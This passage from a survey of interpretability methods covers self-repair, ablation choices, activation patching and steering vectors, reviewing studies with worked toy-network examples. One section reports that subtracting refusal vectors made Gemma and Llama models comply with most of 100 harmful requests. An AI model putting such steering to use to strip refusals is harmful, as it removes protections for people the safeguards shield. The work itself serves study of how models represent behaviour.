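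Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, show how removing a component can lower a word's logit by less than the component added. Suppose one component adds x to the logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first component also removes most or all of the subtraction, so the logit falls by as little as 0.3x. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the component's direct effect. If a head's direct effect goes from 0.5 to 0 and the logit drops by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

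Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair depended on removing whole layers or on using factual prompts. They replaced single attention heads in several families of models, including Pythia-1B, which they ran on a million tokens of its training data. Many heads in the later layers still showed self-repair, though it was incomplete on average and very uneven. The same head could be almost fully repaired on one token and hardly at all on the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head. For one head in Pythia-410M with sizeable direct effects, they found no clear relation between the direct effect on a token and the loss from removing the head.

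Some of the repair comes from normalisation rather than from later components. Before computing the logits, a language model divides its final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. On the tokens where a head mattered most, this made up for around 30 per cent of its direct effect. Rushing and Nanda caution that this figure is a rough indication, since self-repair as a fraction of the direct effect often takes extreme values.

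Networks repair damage that never occurs in normal use, which is puzzling. McGrath and colleagues ruled out dropout, the practice of randomly switching off parts of a network during training, because their model was trained without it. They conjecture that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would reward robustness. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do the same task and that each acts only if the task still needs doing. They also suggest that much self-repair may be a side effect of the experiment, as with normalisation.

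Newer evidence gives the side-effect view some support. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary runs with nothing removed. In five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two contributions. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they reduced it, the opposition weakened. When they removed the contribution altogether, the next layer in some cases added to the missing direction instead, most strongly in early layers. An experimenter who saw only this last result would call it a backup, but it continues a nearly linear trend that includes normal operation. Patrawala and colleagues caution that full removal puts the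 model in states it never otherwise reaches, where a separate mechanism may be responsible. The explanation also can't cover every case, since they found no such correction between neighbouring layers in GPT-2, the model in which researchers first described backup heads.

When researchers use ablation to find important components, the size of the compensation matters more than its origin. Heimersheim and Nanda note that if later layers restore 70 per cent of an effect, the remaining 30 per cent is usually still large enough to notice. Rushing and Nanda agree that a search for circuits can tolerate this, because a few components matter far more than the rest. But uneven compensation can push components near the threshold to either side of it, and a ranking by ablation effect can put a heavily compensated component below one that contributes less but has no backup.

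### What to put in a component's place

Removing a component from a running network means giving it some other value. Take the AND gate with c = 1, where the output is 1. Next to it, take a second network that stores the first number as h1 = c + 5 and corrects for this later, so that y = (h1 − 5)·h2. The two networks give the same output for every input. Under ablation of h1 they give:

| Replacement for h1 | Output when h1 = c | Output when h1 = c + 5 |
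|---|---|---|
| Its value on an input with c = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Its average over both inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Zero | 0 | −5 |
| Its value on another input with c = 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row h1 appears necessary, in the last it appears irrelevant, and using the average gives a result in between. Using zero gives a sensible result in one network and an absurd one in the other, only because of how the second network happens to store the number. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes that some projects used zeros and others used averages, but it prefers values from another input.

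Rushing and Nanda show that the choice of replacement value can change the conclusion of an ablation test in a real model. For one head in Pythia-160M, they took the tokens where its direct effect was largest and measured how often ablating it reduced the divisor in the normalisation step. This happened on about 91 per cent of tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99 per cent when they used its average output, and on every token when they set it to zero. They also studied a head in the last layer, where no later head or feed-forward block can compensate. Setting its output to zero sometimes raised the score of the correct word even though the head had been raising that score, so zero ablation would make a helpful head look harmful on those tokens.

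Using values from another input requires choosing that input, and the choice determines which components the test can detect, as the Colosseum prompts showed. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend prompts that differ only slightly when looking for components. They recommend confirming a finished circuit with prompts that vary everything it is meant to handle, while applying noise to all components outside it. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is sufficient on those prompts, but it may still contain parts that the task doesn't need.

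Results also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda restored feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts. When they corrupted the subject with random noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16, as in the original causal tracing work. When they swapped in another subject instead, the peak almost disappeared. Across settings, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as swapping did.

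Zhang and Nanda also tested GPT2-small on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". On clean prompts, the attention heads that copy the right name to the end put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". With noise on the second "John", they put 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Restoring the heads that normally guide them recovered all of the model's preference for "Mary" in the swapped prompts but only about half in the noised ones. Zhang and Nanda infer that noise both removes the information and disrupts the mechanism that uses it. They don't conclude that results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping gave the sharper peaks. Their experiments all used denoising, so they don't establish how far noising depends on the same choices.

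### What a rerun can settle

Mueller writes that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in networks because researchers control the whole computation, but Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". Whether h1 was necessary for the output on a particular prompt looks like a counterfactual question by their definition, since it depends on whether changing h1 would have changed that output.

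Mueller is an author of both papers, and the two positions are closer than they sound. Joshi and colleagues define a counterfactual as the outcome for the same instance under an *unobserved* intervention. In a network, we can observe that outcome by rerunning the same input with the intervention applied. In their example about refusal, Joshi and colleagues accept that such a result holds for the run in question, but reject extending it to other inputs without a model of the underlying structure. So a rerun determines exactly whether a given component is necessary for a given input, replacement value and measure of the output.

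A necessity test doesn't show whether a component is necessary on other inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda limit every patching claim to the kind of prompts used to test it. There is good reason for this limit, because self-repair varies from token to token, and a head that passes a necessity test on a thousand prompts may have a working backup on the next.

A rerun also doesn't show that no other component has the same effect. In an OR gate, an experimenter can find that h1 is sufficient without learning whether h2 is too. To rule out every alternative, an experimenter would have to test combinations of components, and the 144 attention heads of GPT2-small have about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations. Mueller suggests greedy searches as a compromise, like the one Vig and colleagues used to build their group of ten heads. Such a search adds whichever component helps most at each step, so it can stall on an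 AND gate, where neither component helps without the other.

More reruns don't help with choosing a replacement value. The output "without h1" is undefined until the researcher specifies what h1 should be instead. Using a value from a matched prompt tests whether the output depends on the difference between the two prompts. Using an average tests whether it depends on how this prompt differs from the usual one. Zero is a poor stand-in for missing information, but it is the right choice for an engineer who wants to know what deleting the component will break.

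## Steering: what the effect of an added vector shows

Adding 1 to h3 in the toy network raised the output by 3, although no input ever changes h3. Researchers do something similar when they steer a language model. They choose a layer and add a fixed vector to the activation there while the model runs, so that the later layers receive

h(x) + αv

instead of h(x). Here v is the steering vector and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the activation the other way. Some researchers add the vector once, at the last token of the prompt, and others add it at every token, including those the model has just written.

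### Where the vector comes from

The usual recipe needs two sets of prompts, one that shows a behaviour (x⁺) and one that doesn't (x⁻):

v = average of h(x⁺) − average of h(x⁻)

Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition in 2023. In 2024, Nina Rimsky and colleagues extended it to contrastive activation addition, which averages over many pairs of prompts. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues call this the standard construction in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026).

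A difference between averages contains everything that differs between the two sets, whether or not the model uses it. In the toy network, contrasting c = 1 with c = 0 gives v = (1, 1, 0). Half of its squared length lies along h2, which does not affect the output, so adding v raises the output by 2, the same amount as adding (1, 0, 0).

The average difference can also be a poor summary of the individual pairs, as it was for Du and colleagues' sentiment texts. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering is more reliable when the differences within individual pairs point in roughly the same direction as their average.

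### Small pushes and large ones

The steering effect on input x is

S(α) = y(x | do(h := h(x) + αv)) − y(x)

This is a curve, and a paper that reports a single number has picked one point on it. Near α = 0 the curve is almost straight, with a slope equal to the derivative of the output along v. If g is the gradient, the list of the output's derivatives with respect to each number in the activation, then

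S(α) ≈ α (g · v)

In the toy network g is (2, 0, 3) on every input, and because the network is linear the formula is exact at any strength:

| Direction | Natural indirect effect | Steering effect of adding 1 |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | 2 |
| h2 | 0 | 0 |
| h3 | 0 | 3 |

Of the three directions, h3 has the strongest steering effect, but it does not mediate any of the input's effect on the output. The derivative measures how the later computation responds to a change in h, whereas mediation also requires the input to change h. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, write that moving an activation along a path will change behaviour "only if" the activation mediates the effect of input on output. h3 is a counterexample under Pearl's definition of mediation, but the statement is trivially true under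 the broader definition in Mueller and colleagues' survey.

A vector made from a difference in averages supplies part of the missing link, because switching from the x⁻ prompts to the x⁺ prompts shifts the average activation by exactly v. In the toy network, steering with v = (1, 1, 0) and α = 1 when c = 0 produces the same activation as c = 1, so the effect on the output is a natural indirect effect through the whole layer. At α = 3, the activation is (3, 3, 0) and the output is 6, neither of which any input produces without steering.

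Steering can also miss a mediator if the added vector is too small. Suppose a component's activation h equals c, and the output is 1 if h exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. When c = 0, adding 0.3 to h doesn't change the output, and the derivative there is also 0. But patching in 1, the value h takes when c = 1, changes the output to 1, so the whole effect of c passes through h.

Language models' responses to steering fall between a proportional change and an abrupt switch. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used the derivative to predict how far steering would shift a model's preference between two answer letters, and compared the predictions with the actual shifts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. At a steering strength of α = 0.2, the predictions explained 91 per cent of the variation. At α = 0.8, the strength used in the paper's main experiments,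 they explained 68 per cent.

Azizi and colleagues examined the second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes as the vector changes. In three models of similar size, the sharpest direction was at least 50 times as curved as the flattest one they estimated, and in one case 3,727 times. The 15 sharpest directions held only 1 to 5 per cent of a steering vector's squared length. Subtracting that part barely changed the effect on the next token but improved the steering of longer generated passages in all 25 conditions they tried, so a component with little effect on the next token may still matter over a longer passage.

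Strong steering may also take the activation through states that the model never reaches without steering. Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and found that the average activations for the seven answers lie around a loop. They then moved the activation in small steps from one day's average to another's. When they followed the loop, the model's answer passed through the days in order. When they followed a straight line, as adding a vector does, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint other words sometimes became more likely than any single day of the week.

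A successful steering experiment gives researchers a way to change the output for the model, prompts, strengths and measure they tested. A different measure can reverse the result. Gao and colleagues applied a published refusal vector to two Llama-2 models. It produced a large gain on multiple-choice questions but no increase in refusals when the models wrote freely. A vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) showed the opposite pattern.

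Even a robust effect from adding v doesn't show that the model's own activations move along v, that v is the only vector with this effect, or that v represents the concept it is named after.

### Random vectors of equal length

Adding any large enough vector will disturb a network, so a common control is to add random vectors of the same length as v and check whether they have a similar effect. The lengths have to match because doubling the length of a small vector doubles its effect.

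For a vector v of fixed length, the slope depends only on the angle between v and the gradient. A random vector in a space of d dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/√d with any given direction. In the toy network, where d is only 3, the random-vector control is very hard to pass because about 61 per cent of random vectors as long as (1, 1, 0) change the output by more than 2 in either direction. In a language model with d = 4,096, the typical cosine is about 0.016. Gao and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.33 between steering vectors and the average gradient. A steering vector with that cosine has about twenty times the effect of a typical random one. In a large model, a steering vector should at least pass this control.

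*Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector. When two random directions defined the plane, the rotation had little or no effect in five of six models.

Gao and colleagues also asked what a vector controls once its effect exceeds that of random vectors. Their main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. For instance, cooking on a boat is taboo for the engineer and expected of the chef. The prompt listed the options as A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. The researchers took the activation just before the answer and computed steering vectors from one label to another, such as taboo to expected. From the steering effect, they subtracted the average effect of five random vectors of equal length. After this subtraction, steering increased the logarithm of the ratio between the target letter's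 probability and the other letter's by 4.63, which means the ratio grew about a hundredfold.

This effect could reflect control over social judgement or only over the answer letter, because the target label and the target letter always went together. To separate the two, the researchers kept the vectors and reassigned the letters. If A now means "expected" and C means "normal", a vector that carries "expected" should favour A, while one that carries the old letter should favour C. Across the five possible reassignments, the shift towards the old letter ranged from 3.00 to 4.13, and the shift towards the named label from −0.97 to 2.18. When the researchers computed the vector from activations at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, 98 per cent of the letter effect disappeared.

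The pattern isn't universal. On Social Chemistry 101, where the labels are bad, ok and good, the average effect followed the label. In one of the four models, Qwen, the effect also favoured the label on NormBank when the researchers varied the set of letters and the order of the options as well. So steering vectors sometimes carry the concept they are named after, but a comparison with random vectors can't show when. It only rules out the possibility that any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect.

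In a stricter control, Gao and colleagues confined the random vectors to the few directions (4 to 16 per model) to which the letter scores were most sensitive. These vectors disturbed the answer probabilities almost as much as the part of the steering vector lying in those directions, but produced only about 4 per cent as much shift towards the target letter. The steering vector's particular direction therefore mattered, even among directions to which the model is highly sensitive.

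### Whether the vector is unique

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that the effect of steering can never single out one vector. Let J(x) be the Jacobian, the matrix that holds the derivative of every logit with respect to every number in the activation on prompt x. Their argument runs:

1. For small α, steering changes the logits by approximately αJ(x)v.
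2. The Jacobian has a null space, meaning that some nonzero vectors v₀ satisfy Jv₀ = 0. Adding them to the activation has no effect on the logits.
3. Therefore J(v + v₀) = Jv, and steering with v + v₀ gives the same logits as steering with v.
4. Any multiple of v₀ will do, so infinitely many vectors in different directions have the same effect as v, and no measurement of outputs can tell them apart.

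The toy network shows this. With y as the only output, J is (2, 0, 3), and both (0, 1, 0) and (3, 0, −2) are inert. Subtracting a third of (3, 0, −2) from (1, 0, 0) gives (0, 0, ⅔), which raises the output by 2, just as (1, 0, 0) does. Someone who sees only the output can't distinguish steering along h1, the mediator, from steering along h3.

The argument carries over to a language model only if the Jacobian has a null space. This isn't guaranteed, because these models have far more logits (about 50,000) than numbers in an activation (a few thousand). Venkatesh and Kurapath assume only that steering can have some effect, which doesn't establish a null space. For that, they cite evidence that the "effective" rank, which ignores directions with very small effects, is well below d. Since those directions can still have some effect, the evidence supports only near equivalence between vectors.

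The inert directions may also differ from prompt to prompt. In the AND gate, y = h1·h2, the gradient is (0, 0) when c = 0, so a small push in any direction is inert. When c = 1, the gradient is (1, 1), so only small pushes along (1, −1) are inert. Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent if they give the same outputs on every prompt and at every strength, but their proof takes v₀ from the null space of one Jacobian and applies v₀ to all prompts.

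The proof requires a vector that is inert on every prompt. If 60 of 4,096 directions mattered on each prompt, and those directions were unrelated from one prompt to the next, 69 prompts could leave no direction inert on all of them. In reality, the directions that matter on different prompts overlap. Gao and colleagues' 4 to 16 sensitive directions captured 93 per cent of the squared length of the gradients on new prompts. But those gradients concerned only the preference among three answer letters, a tiny part of the output.

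Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, using steering vectors v for five traits, including formality and sentiment. They steered the models with v and with v + v⊥, where v⊥ is a random vector of length 1 at right angles to v, and used classifiers to score the trait in the resulting text. Cohen's d, the difference between the two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, was 0.119 on average for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. By convention, anything below 0.2 is negligible.

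These small differences can arise without a null space. A vector at right angles to v can still have an effect. In the toy network, h3 is at right angles to h1 and has a larger effect. A random direction has a small effect on any single score because the space has so many dimensions, and the random-vector controls depend on this. The length of v also matters, but the description of the test doesn't give it. If v is much longer than 1, then v and v + v⊥ are almost the same vector.

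Some other results are less favourable. When the researchers tried 50 directions for each trait, the average d exceeded 0.2 for three of the ten combinations of trait and model, reaching 0.291 for sentiment in Qwen. In a test across different kinds of prompts, d was around 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the same kind of prompts used to derive the vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but calculating d already involves dividing by the spread of the scores, so noisier scores alone wouldn't raise it.

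Venkatesh and Kurapath's measurements of the logits are more direct, and here the added vector had the same length as v. An inert vector would not have moved the logits, but this one moved them 85 to 105 per cent as far as v did in Qwen, and 54 to 84 per cent as far in Llama. Venkatesh and Kurapath compare the shift from adding the vector with the shift from replacing v by a random vector, and report ratios of 0.47 to 0.73 as a sign of equivalence. Replacing a vector with another of equal length at right angles to it moves the activation √2 times as far as adding a vector of that length. We would therefore expect a ratio of 1/√2, or 0.71, if all directions mattered equally, and Qwen's ratios run from 0.67 to 0.73.

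The two sets of results are compatible because a random vector can change thousands of logits without systematically changing how formal the text is. On this evidence, v and v + v⊥ may be interchangeable for a formality score, but they are not interchangeable for the whole output, so they do not meet the definition of equivalence.

The estimates of the null space's size also have problems. For Llama, with d = 4,096 and a rank of 57, the inert share should be (4,096 − 57)/4,096, or 98.6 per cent, but the paper gives 94.3. For Qwen, with d = 2,048 and a rank of 139, it should be 93.2 per cent, not 86.1. The printed figures match d = 1,000. The correct figures would help the argument if the ranks described the Jacobian, but the ranks describe how activations vary over 200 prompts, so they can't exceed 200 whatever the network does with those activations. In the toy network, h3 never varies,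 so this method would count it as inert. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't check whether the two null spaces coincide.

None of the effect sizes above compares steered text with unsteered text, so they don't show how much v changed the trait scores. The sweep over strengths does include α = 0 as the start of each plotted curve. If steering hardly changed the scores, then v, v + v⊥ and most other vectors would look equivalent. For sentiment in Llama, two methods produced vectors with a cosine of −0.54, yet their effects differed by a d of only 0.19. Vectors that point in largely opposite directions could share a strong effect, but it would be less surprising if neither had one.

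Gao and colleagues provide better support for non-uniqueness. They split each NormBank vector into the part within the sensitive directions and the remainder. The first part had 15.4 per cent of the squared length and kept 96.3 per cent of the letter effect. The remainder, with 84.6 per cent of the squared length, kept 1.0 per cent of the effect, and stretching it to the full length of v didn't help. Most of the vector could therefore be replaced with little change to this effect. A vector of the same length as v along the average gradient had 1.94 times the effect.

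In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) obtained refusal vectors by three methods and compared the steered models with the unsteered ones. Gemma 2 2B complied with none of 100 harmful requests without steering, and with 80 to 84 when the researchers subtracted any one of the three vectors. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 2 without steering and 81 to 85 with it. The vectors had similar effects even though the cosines between them were only 0.10 to 0.42. The researchers could also set 85 to 96 per cent of the entries in a vector to zero and keep most of its effect. The remaining entries were in the same positions in different vectors more often than chance would predict, so the vectors may share the entries that produce the effect and differ mainly in the rest.

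### How a steering effect reaches the output

Cheng and colleagues mainly asked which components the vector acts through. This is a mediation analysis in which the cause is the added vector, rather than a change of prompt from "nurse" to "man" as in Vig and colleagues' study. The prompt stays the same, so x stands for the unsteered run and x′ for the steered one. The mediators are components in later layers.

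To test a mediator, the researchers steered the model but held one kind of component at its unsteered values. The part of the steering effect that remains is the natural direct effect with respect to that component, and the part that disappears is Robins and Greenland's total indirect effect. They measured the share of responses in which the model complied. Steering should raise this share on harmful requests, while adding the vector should make the model refuse harmless ones. With no component held fixed, steering changed the share by about 89 percentage points on average across three models.

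An attention head computes scores that determine how much to take from each token and values that determine what to take. Cheng and colleagues froze the scores and the values separately. They also removed the steering vector's direct contribution to the values, or to the input of the feed-forward blocks, while keeping any changes that arrived through other components.

| Blocked route | Average loss of steering effect (percentage points) |
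|---|---|
| Attention scores | 8.83 |
| Attention values | 64.00 |
| Direct contribution to attention values | 47.00 |
| Direct contribution to feed-forward blocks | 45.17 |

The vector's effect comes mainly from changing what the attention heads copy, and very little comes from changing which positions they attend to. The losses from intervening on attention scores, attention values and feed-forward blocks sum to 118 points, more than the whole effect, because the routes overlap. For example, the vector can change a feed-forward block's output, which then changes the values in a later head. Intervening on either the block or the values blocks this route, so both losses include it.

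Cheng and colleagues also searched for circuits, using gradients to approximate the indirect effect of each connection between components. In Gemma, 900 of 8,790 connections accounted for 85 per cent of the steering effect on the next-word scores, and a similar fraction was enough in the other two models. In Gemma and Llama, the circuits for the three vectors overlapped by about 90 per cent, and a circuit found with one vector also accounted for most of the effect of another. Random circuits twice as large accounted for less than 10 per cent. The search used only prompts on which steering had worked, and all the vectors concerned refusal, so steering other behaviours may work through different circuits.

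These experiments trace the path from the added vector to the output, but they don't establish that ordinary refusal takes the same path. Attention scores might matter a lot when the model recognises a harmful request, even though steering with a vector added partway through the network can work without them. Suppose we add a component m = 3·h3 to the toy network, so that y = 2·h1 + m. Adding 1 to h3 raises both m and the output by 3, and holding m at 0 removes this effect. So m mediates all of the effect of steering along h3 and none of the effect of c.

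## Experiments on whether detection or mediation predicts control

In the toy network, h2 detects the concept c without affecting the output, and h3 can change the output without responding to c, but trained models may not be like this. If the directions that detect a concept, or the components that mediate its effect, were usually also the best places to change a model's behaviour, researchers could infer the others from one measurement. Several groups have tested this by taking two measurements on the same components.

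### Erasing what a probe can find

Yanai Elazar and colleagues made an early comparison in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). They tested whether BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, uses properties such as part of speech. For each property, they trained a linear probe and removed from the activations the directions it relied on, then repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common answer. They measured how much worse BERT became at filling in words and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. The original probe's accuracy did not predict the drop in performance, and BERT could do without some properties that a probe finds easily.

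In the toy network, this procedure would erase both h1 and h2, because c can be decoded from either one. With c = 1, the output would fall from 2 to 0. This drop would show that the network uses c somewhere in the layer, but not that it uses h1 and ignores h2. Erasure also doesn't show what happens when someone pushes the activation further along a direction that detects the concept.

### Directions that detect a concept and suppress it

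In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found directions for which steering toward a concept reliably produces less of it, the opposite of what most people who steer models expect. They studied single attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, with five concepts: corrigibility (accepting correction), wealth-seeking, myopia (preferring rewards that come sooner), refusal and truthfulness. They computed each head's vector in the usual way, as the difference between its average activations on texts with and without the concept.

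They measured detection by the AUC, which is the probability that a random text with the concept extends further along the vector than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. An inverted steering vector has to meet three conditions:

- Its AUC is high.
- Its inverted effect is large. This is the highest average concept score at any strength α ≤ 0, minus the lowest at any α ≥ 0.
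- The rank correlation between α and the concept score is strongly negative, so more steering means less of the concept almost throughout.

The analysis includes only steering strengths at which the model still answers properly. Both ranges include α = 0, so the inverted effect can never be negative, which is why the rank correlation is also necessary. For example, if the concept score is 1 without steering and 3 at both extremes, the inverted effect is 2, but so is the corresponding effect for a regular vector, and this vector is neither regular nor inverted.

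In multiple-choice tests, Torop and colleagues steered every head with an AUC above 0.85 (0.8 for truthfulness) at more than 40 strengths. For each of the 15 pairs of model and concept, they picked the three strongest inverted vectors and the three strongest regular ones, then measured all 90 again on new questions. One inverted vector came from a head in Qwen that detected wealth-seeking with an AUC of 0.97, but each increase in strength made the model less likely to choose the wealth-seeking answer. Inversion isn't limited to one model or concept, but the equal numbers of inverted and regular vectors don't measure how common it is, because the researchers selected three of each.

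A small change to the toy network produces an inverted vector. Let the weight on h2 be −1 instead of 0:

y = 2·h1 − h2 + 3·h3

Switching c from 0 to 1 now raises the output from 0 to 1. A probe can still decode c perfectly from h2, but adding 1 to h2 lowers the output by 1. The natural indirect effect of c through h2 is also −1, so mediation, but not detection, predicts the direction of control in this network. Real models also contain components that counteract the rest, such as the late feed-forward blocks in McGrath and colleagues' model that lower the top word's score. Patching could help to determine whether inverted heads do the same.

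Torop and colleagues looked instead at what steering one head does to later heads. They stopped at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, and measured how far each later head's activation r moved along that head's own concept vector μ:

response(α) = average of [(r with steering − r without) · μ] ÷ standard deviation of (r · μ)

Torop and colleagues average the slope of this response against α over all the later heads that detect the concept well, and call the result a spoof score. Steering with a regular vector usually moved later heads as if the concept were present, and steering with an inverted one usually moved them as if it were absent. The sign of the score alone correctly classified 81 per cent of the 90 vectors as regular or inverted. Ranking the vectors by score separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.91, which rose to 0.99 for the 36 vectors with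 the clearest effects. They treat the score as a symptom of the heads' different causal roles rather than as an explanation.

The score is useful in Inference-Time Intervention, a 2023 method that steers a model through the heads that best detect a concept, using the same sign for all of them. If some of those heads are inverted, they work against the others. Torop and colleagues reversed the sign for every head with a negative spoof score and compared this version with the original on free-form answers graded by another language model. They ran 30 experiments, trying both to promote and to suppress each concept in each model. Reversing signs improved the results in 27 of them, by between 0.9 and 138 per cent, and the three failures were all in Qwen. With a few hundred test questions per concept, a gain of 0.9 per cent could easily be chance.

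The uncorrected method can go badly wrong, as it did for truthfulness in Gemma. The truthfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.71 without steering, stayed at 0.71 with steering towards truthfulness, and rose to 0.75 with steering away from it. With the signs corrected, steering towards truthfulness raised the score to 0.82 and steering away lowered it to 0.65.

### Averages and individual inputs

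An inverted steering vector moves the average the wrong way. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Daniel Tan and colleagues found that a vector can also move the average the right way while pushing many individual inputs the wrong way. According to Torop and colleagues, such inputs made up 3 to 50 per cent of examples in the combinations of model, dataset and layer where Tan's group saw the effect.

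Average effects in steering and mediation experiments can hide changes in opposite directions. Suppose steering raises a score by 1 on 70 inputs and lowers it by 1 on 30. The average change is 0.4, the same as if the score had risen by 0.4 on every input. With an even split, the average is 0, as if the vector did nothing. For mediation, suppose a network takes inputs c and s, where s is either 1 or −1, and computes h1 = c and y = s·h1. If both values of s are equally common, the average effect of steering along h1 is 0, and so is the average natural indirect effect through it, although h1 determines the size and sign of every change in y for a given s. Readers can spot this if a paper reports how many inputs the output rose and fell on, as well as the average.

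*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examines why some behaviours are harder to steer than others, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of two-way choices about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Agreement between individual pairs predicted reliable steering, and so did how well the activations for examples with and without the behaviour separate along the steering vector. Seven wordings of the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and a behaviour that was easy to steer with one tended to be easy with the others. The thesis concludes that steering fails when a single straight direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour.

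In that work, better detection goes with better control, but Torop and colleagues found an inverted head with an AUC of 0.97. The results may differ because the thesis adds vectors to a layer's whole activation, while Torop and colleagues add them to a single head. In the network with y = 2·h1 − h2 + 3·h3, adding the whole difference (1, 1, 0) raises the output by 1, just as switching c does, because it includes h1's contribution as well as h2's. Adding only the part along h2 lowers the output. A layer's detection score could therefore predict control fairly well even though the scores of single heads do not. This is a conjecture, because the two projects used different models and mostly different behaviours.

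### Perfect probes and weak control

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared whole methods by how well they change what a model writes. The experiments used GPT2-small, Gemma2-2b, Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b, with 210 open-ended prompts (such as "What is your favorite dad joke?") and ten topics, including coffee, chess and yoga. An intervention succeeded if the topic's word appeared in the next 30 tokens. To compare methods fairly, the researchers measured each intervention by its length relative to the original activation.

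Four interpretability methods took part:

- Linear probes, with the probe's weights serving as the vector to add.
- Sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned collection.
- The logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an intermediate activation, giving a score for every word in the vocabulary. Bhalla and colleagues raised one word's score and converted the scores back into an activation.
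- The tuned lens, which adds a learned correction to the logit lens.

For every model and topic, the probes classified all their test sentences correctly. Yet probes, ordinary steering vectors and sparse autoencoders needed much larger edits than the lenses to get the word into the text. Success also varied between topics and models, and a detection score that is perfect everywhere can't predict that variation. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the probes and steering vectors had learned accidental differences between the training sentences. Some sparse autoencoder features were mislabelled. For example, one labelled as references to coffee sometimes responded to beans.

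At high edit strengths, all the methods produced repetitive text, so Bhalla and colleagues also had a language model rate coherence. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.71 to 0.94. When coherence stayed within one point of normal, the logit lens succeeded about 50 per cent of the time and the tuned lens about 60 per cent. Asking the model to write about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the interpretability methods. GPT2-small was left out of this comparison because it isn't trained to follow instructions.

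The test favours the lenses, because a lens edit raises the score of a particular word and the test checks whether that word appears. Bhalla and colleagues couldn't apply the logit lens when the goal was to make the model write in French, because there was no suitable set of words to raise. Probes and steering vectors pointed in similar directions, and sparse autoencoders in somewhat similar ones, but autoencoder edits were almost at right angles to lens edits even when both succeeded. Bhalla and colleagues speculate that probes, steering vectors and autoencoders mostly detect content already in the text, while lenses detect what the model is about to output.

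This might also help to explain inverted vectors. Torop and colleagues computed their vectors from texts that already contained an answer, then used them to influence an answer the model had not yet given. A head that detects a concept in the text so far does not necessarily promote that concept in the text that follows.

A method that reads intermediate predictions can also work in one model and fail in another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa, which compares the logit lens's word probabilities at an earlier layer with the final ones and favours words whose probability has grown. The idea is that factual knowledge enters gradually, so growth should mark true answers. On multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, DoLa raised Llama 7B's share of correct answers from 26 to 32 per cent. Across the ten models tested, it improved the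 score in two, left it unchanged in five and lowered it in three. In the models the researchers plotted, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers tended to rise sharply at the same layer, so comparing layers does little to tell them apart.

### Building a vector from mediators

The same study includes a test of mediation against control. Eric Todd and colleagues introduced function vectors in 2024 as a compact form of a task that a model has picked up from examples, such as giving a country's capital. The construction starts with mediation:

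1. Run the model on many prompts that each contain ten examples of the task, and average each attention head's activation.
2. Run it on prompts whose examples pair words at random. Patch in one head's average at a time and record how far the correct answer recovers.
3. Add up the averages of the heads with the largest effects.
4. Add the result to an activation while the model answers a question with no examples at all.

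If the heads that mediate a task also give control over it, the model should do about as well as it does with examples. Da Silva and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks (antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation) as part of a project that covered up to 36 models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They also tested task vectors, which are whole activations copied from a prompt with examples, without searching for mediators. The table shows the percentage of model-task pairs that reached each share of the accuracy the model gets with five examples.

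| Method | Half | Three quarters | Nine tenths | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

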